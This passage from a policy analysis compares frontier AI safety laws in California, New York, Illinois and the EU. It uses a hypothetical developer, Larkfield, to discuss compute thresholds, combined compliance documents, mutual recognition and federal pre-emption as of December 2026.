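The difference in thresholds could soon matter to Larkfield. If better training methods let it build its next model with 8 × 10^25 operations, that model would be below the threshold in all three states but at eight times the European one. Few models have crossed the states' threshold. CSIS cites the research group Epoch AI, which was tracking only three in May 2026. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

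CSIS attributes the agreement partly to the people involved. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and then helped lead the drafting of the EU Code, and the same few companies commented on nearly every text. CSIS also finds that bills tended to lose their most controversial provisions and grow more alike as they moved towards passage. The four common elements are therefore good evidence of what companies and legislators will accept, but weak evidence of what would prevent a disaster.

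### One document for several jurisdictions

Crowell & Moring, a law firm, considers the three state laws similar enough for a single compliance programme. Adding the EU takes more work, but Larkfield could do it by following the strictest rule on each point:

- It describes the ten state topics in the detail that New York requires.
- It adds the EU's measurable risk tiers and a section on manipulation.
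- It covers models that only its own staff use, as the states require.
- It sends every amendment to the AI Office within five business days and publishes the text and justification on the same day.

Sensitive details would go in a confidential annex for officials. Larkfield would still have to send separate incident reports, because the authorities and deadlines differ.

A serious disadvantage of a single document is that California could enforce promises Larkfield made for the AI Office. If Larkfield promises to keep a register of every device that stores unreleased weights, California could fine it for failing to do so, even though SB 53 does not require a register. A promise about manipulation would probably carry less risk of a fine, since SB 53 defines a framework as protocols for managing catastrophic risk. Larkfield's lawyers may therefore want clearly separated chapters, or separate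 documents like Anthropic's, even if a single text would cost less and be easier for the public to follow.

### Similar wording and mutual recognition

Because the state laws use similar wording, Larkfield can reuse its text, but it still has to satisfy each authority separately. From 2028, three attorneys general could sue over the same unapproved transfer, for up to $3 million in total if it was a first violation in each state. One court might also consider a change material while another does not.

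Under mutual recognition, each authority would accept the other's decisions. If New York's office had examined Larkfield's security, for example, California would rely on the result. No two of the four jurisdictions have such an arrangement for safety frameworks.

The states do have one-way provisions that let developers follow federal rules in place of state ones. California can designate a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least substantially equivalent to its own, which a developer may then follow instead. New York has a similar provision but requires copies of the reports. Illinois's provision lets federal rules replace its whole Act, provided that they also require outside audits. Thompson Coburn's *Illinois's New Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* points out that a developer that fails to meet the designated federal standard also violates Illinois law. Congress has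 not yet passed a law that the states could designate.

A different Illinois bill, the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), would protect developers that publish a safety protocol and a transparency report from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly. A developer that agreed to be bound by the EU's safety and security requirements would count as meeting those conditions. Recognising the European rules would save Larkfield some work, but the bill combines this with a broad liability shield, which is a poor trade for the people a model might harm.

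Aviation shows both the benefit and the danger of recognition. American and European regulators largely accept each other's aircraft certificates, which saves years of duplicate testing. But it also meant Europe relied heavily on the American review of the 737 MAX. After the second crash, the European regulator grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did, and carried out its own review before letting it fly again. An agreement on AI should likewise let each side reopen a decision when it has reason to doubt the other's work.

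### Federal pre-emption in December 2026

A federal law can displace, or pre-empt, state laws on the same subject. As of early December 2026, no federal statute has displaced the laws of California, New York or Illinois. In 2025, Congress considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. In December of that year, President Trump signed an executive order that created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to restrict some federal funding for states with "onerous" AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) warns that the order could put the federal government in conflict with New York's and California's laws.

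An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. The task force would have to persuade a court that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or with valid federal law. The order also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace state rules. Crowell & Moring doubts that courts would uphold such a standard unless Congress had clearly given the Commission that power. Larkfield would therefore take a considerable risk if it stopped following SB 53 because of the order.

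Congress could settle the matter. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would displace state laws on AI development for three years. It would also create federal duties based on the same main elements as those laws and use independent verification organisations. SB 53 already provides that it does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

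The effect on Larkfield would depend on what Congress put in place of the state laws. If Congress put nothing in their place, Larkfield could drop the second approval, or its whole American framework, without breaking any law written for AI. Its European duties would remain, as would claims for deception or negligence unless Congress displaced those too. If Congress passed its own framework requirement, Larkfield would have one American law to follow, but the public would lose the Illinois audit and New York's requirement for detail unless the federal law included them. Congress could also set a national minimum and let states go further, which would keep those provisions but leave Larkfield with several laws to obey.

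Pre-emption would also stop states from fixing weaknesses as they discover them. On 7 December, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 in the California Assembly. Mowshowitz says the bill would bring SB 53 closer to what it should have been. A three-year ban on such laws would last almost as long as company safety frameworks have existed.
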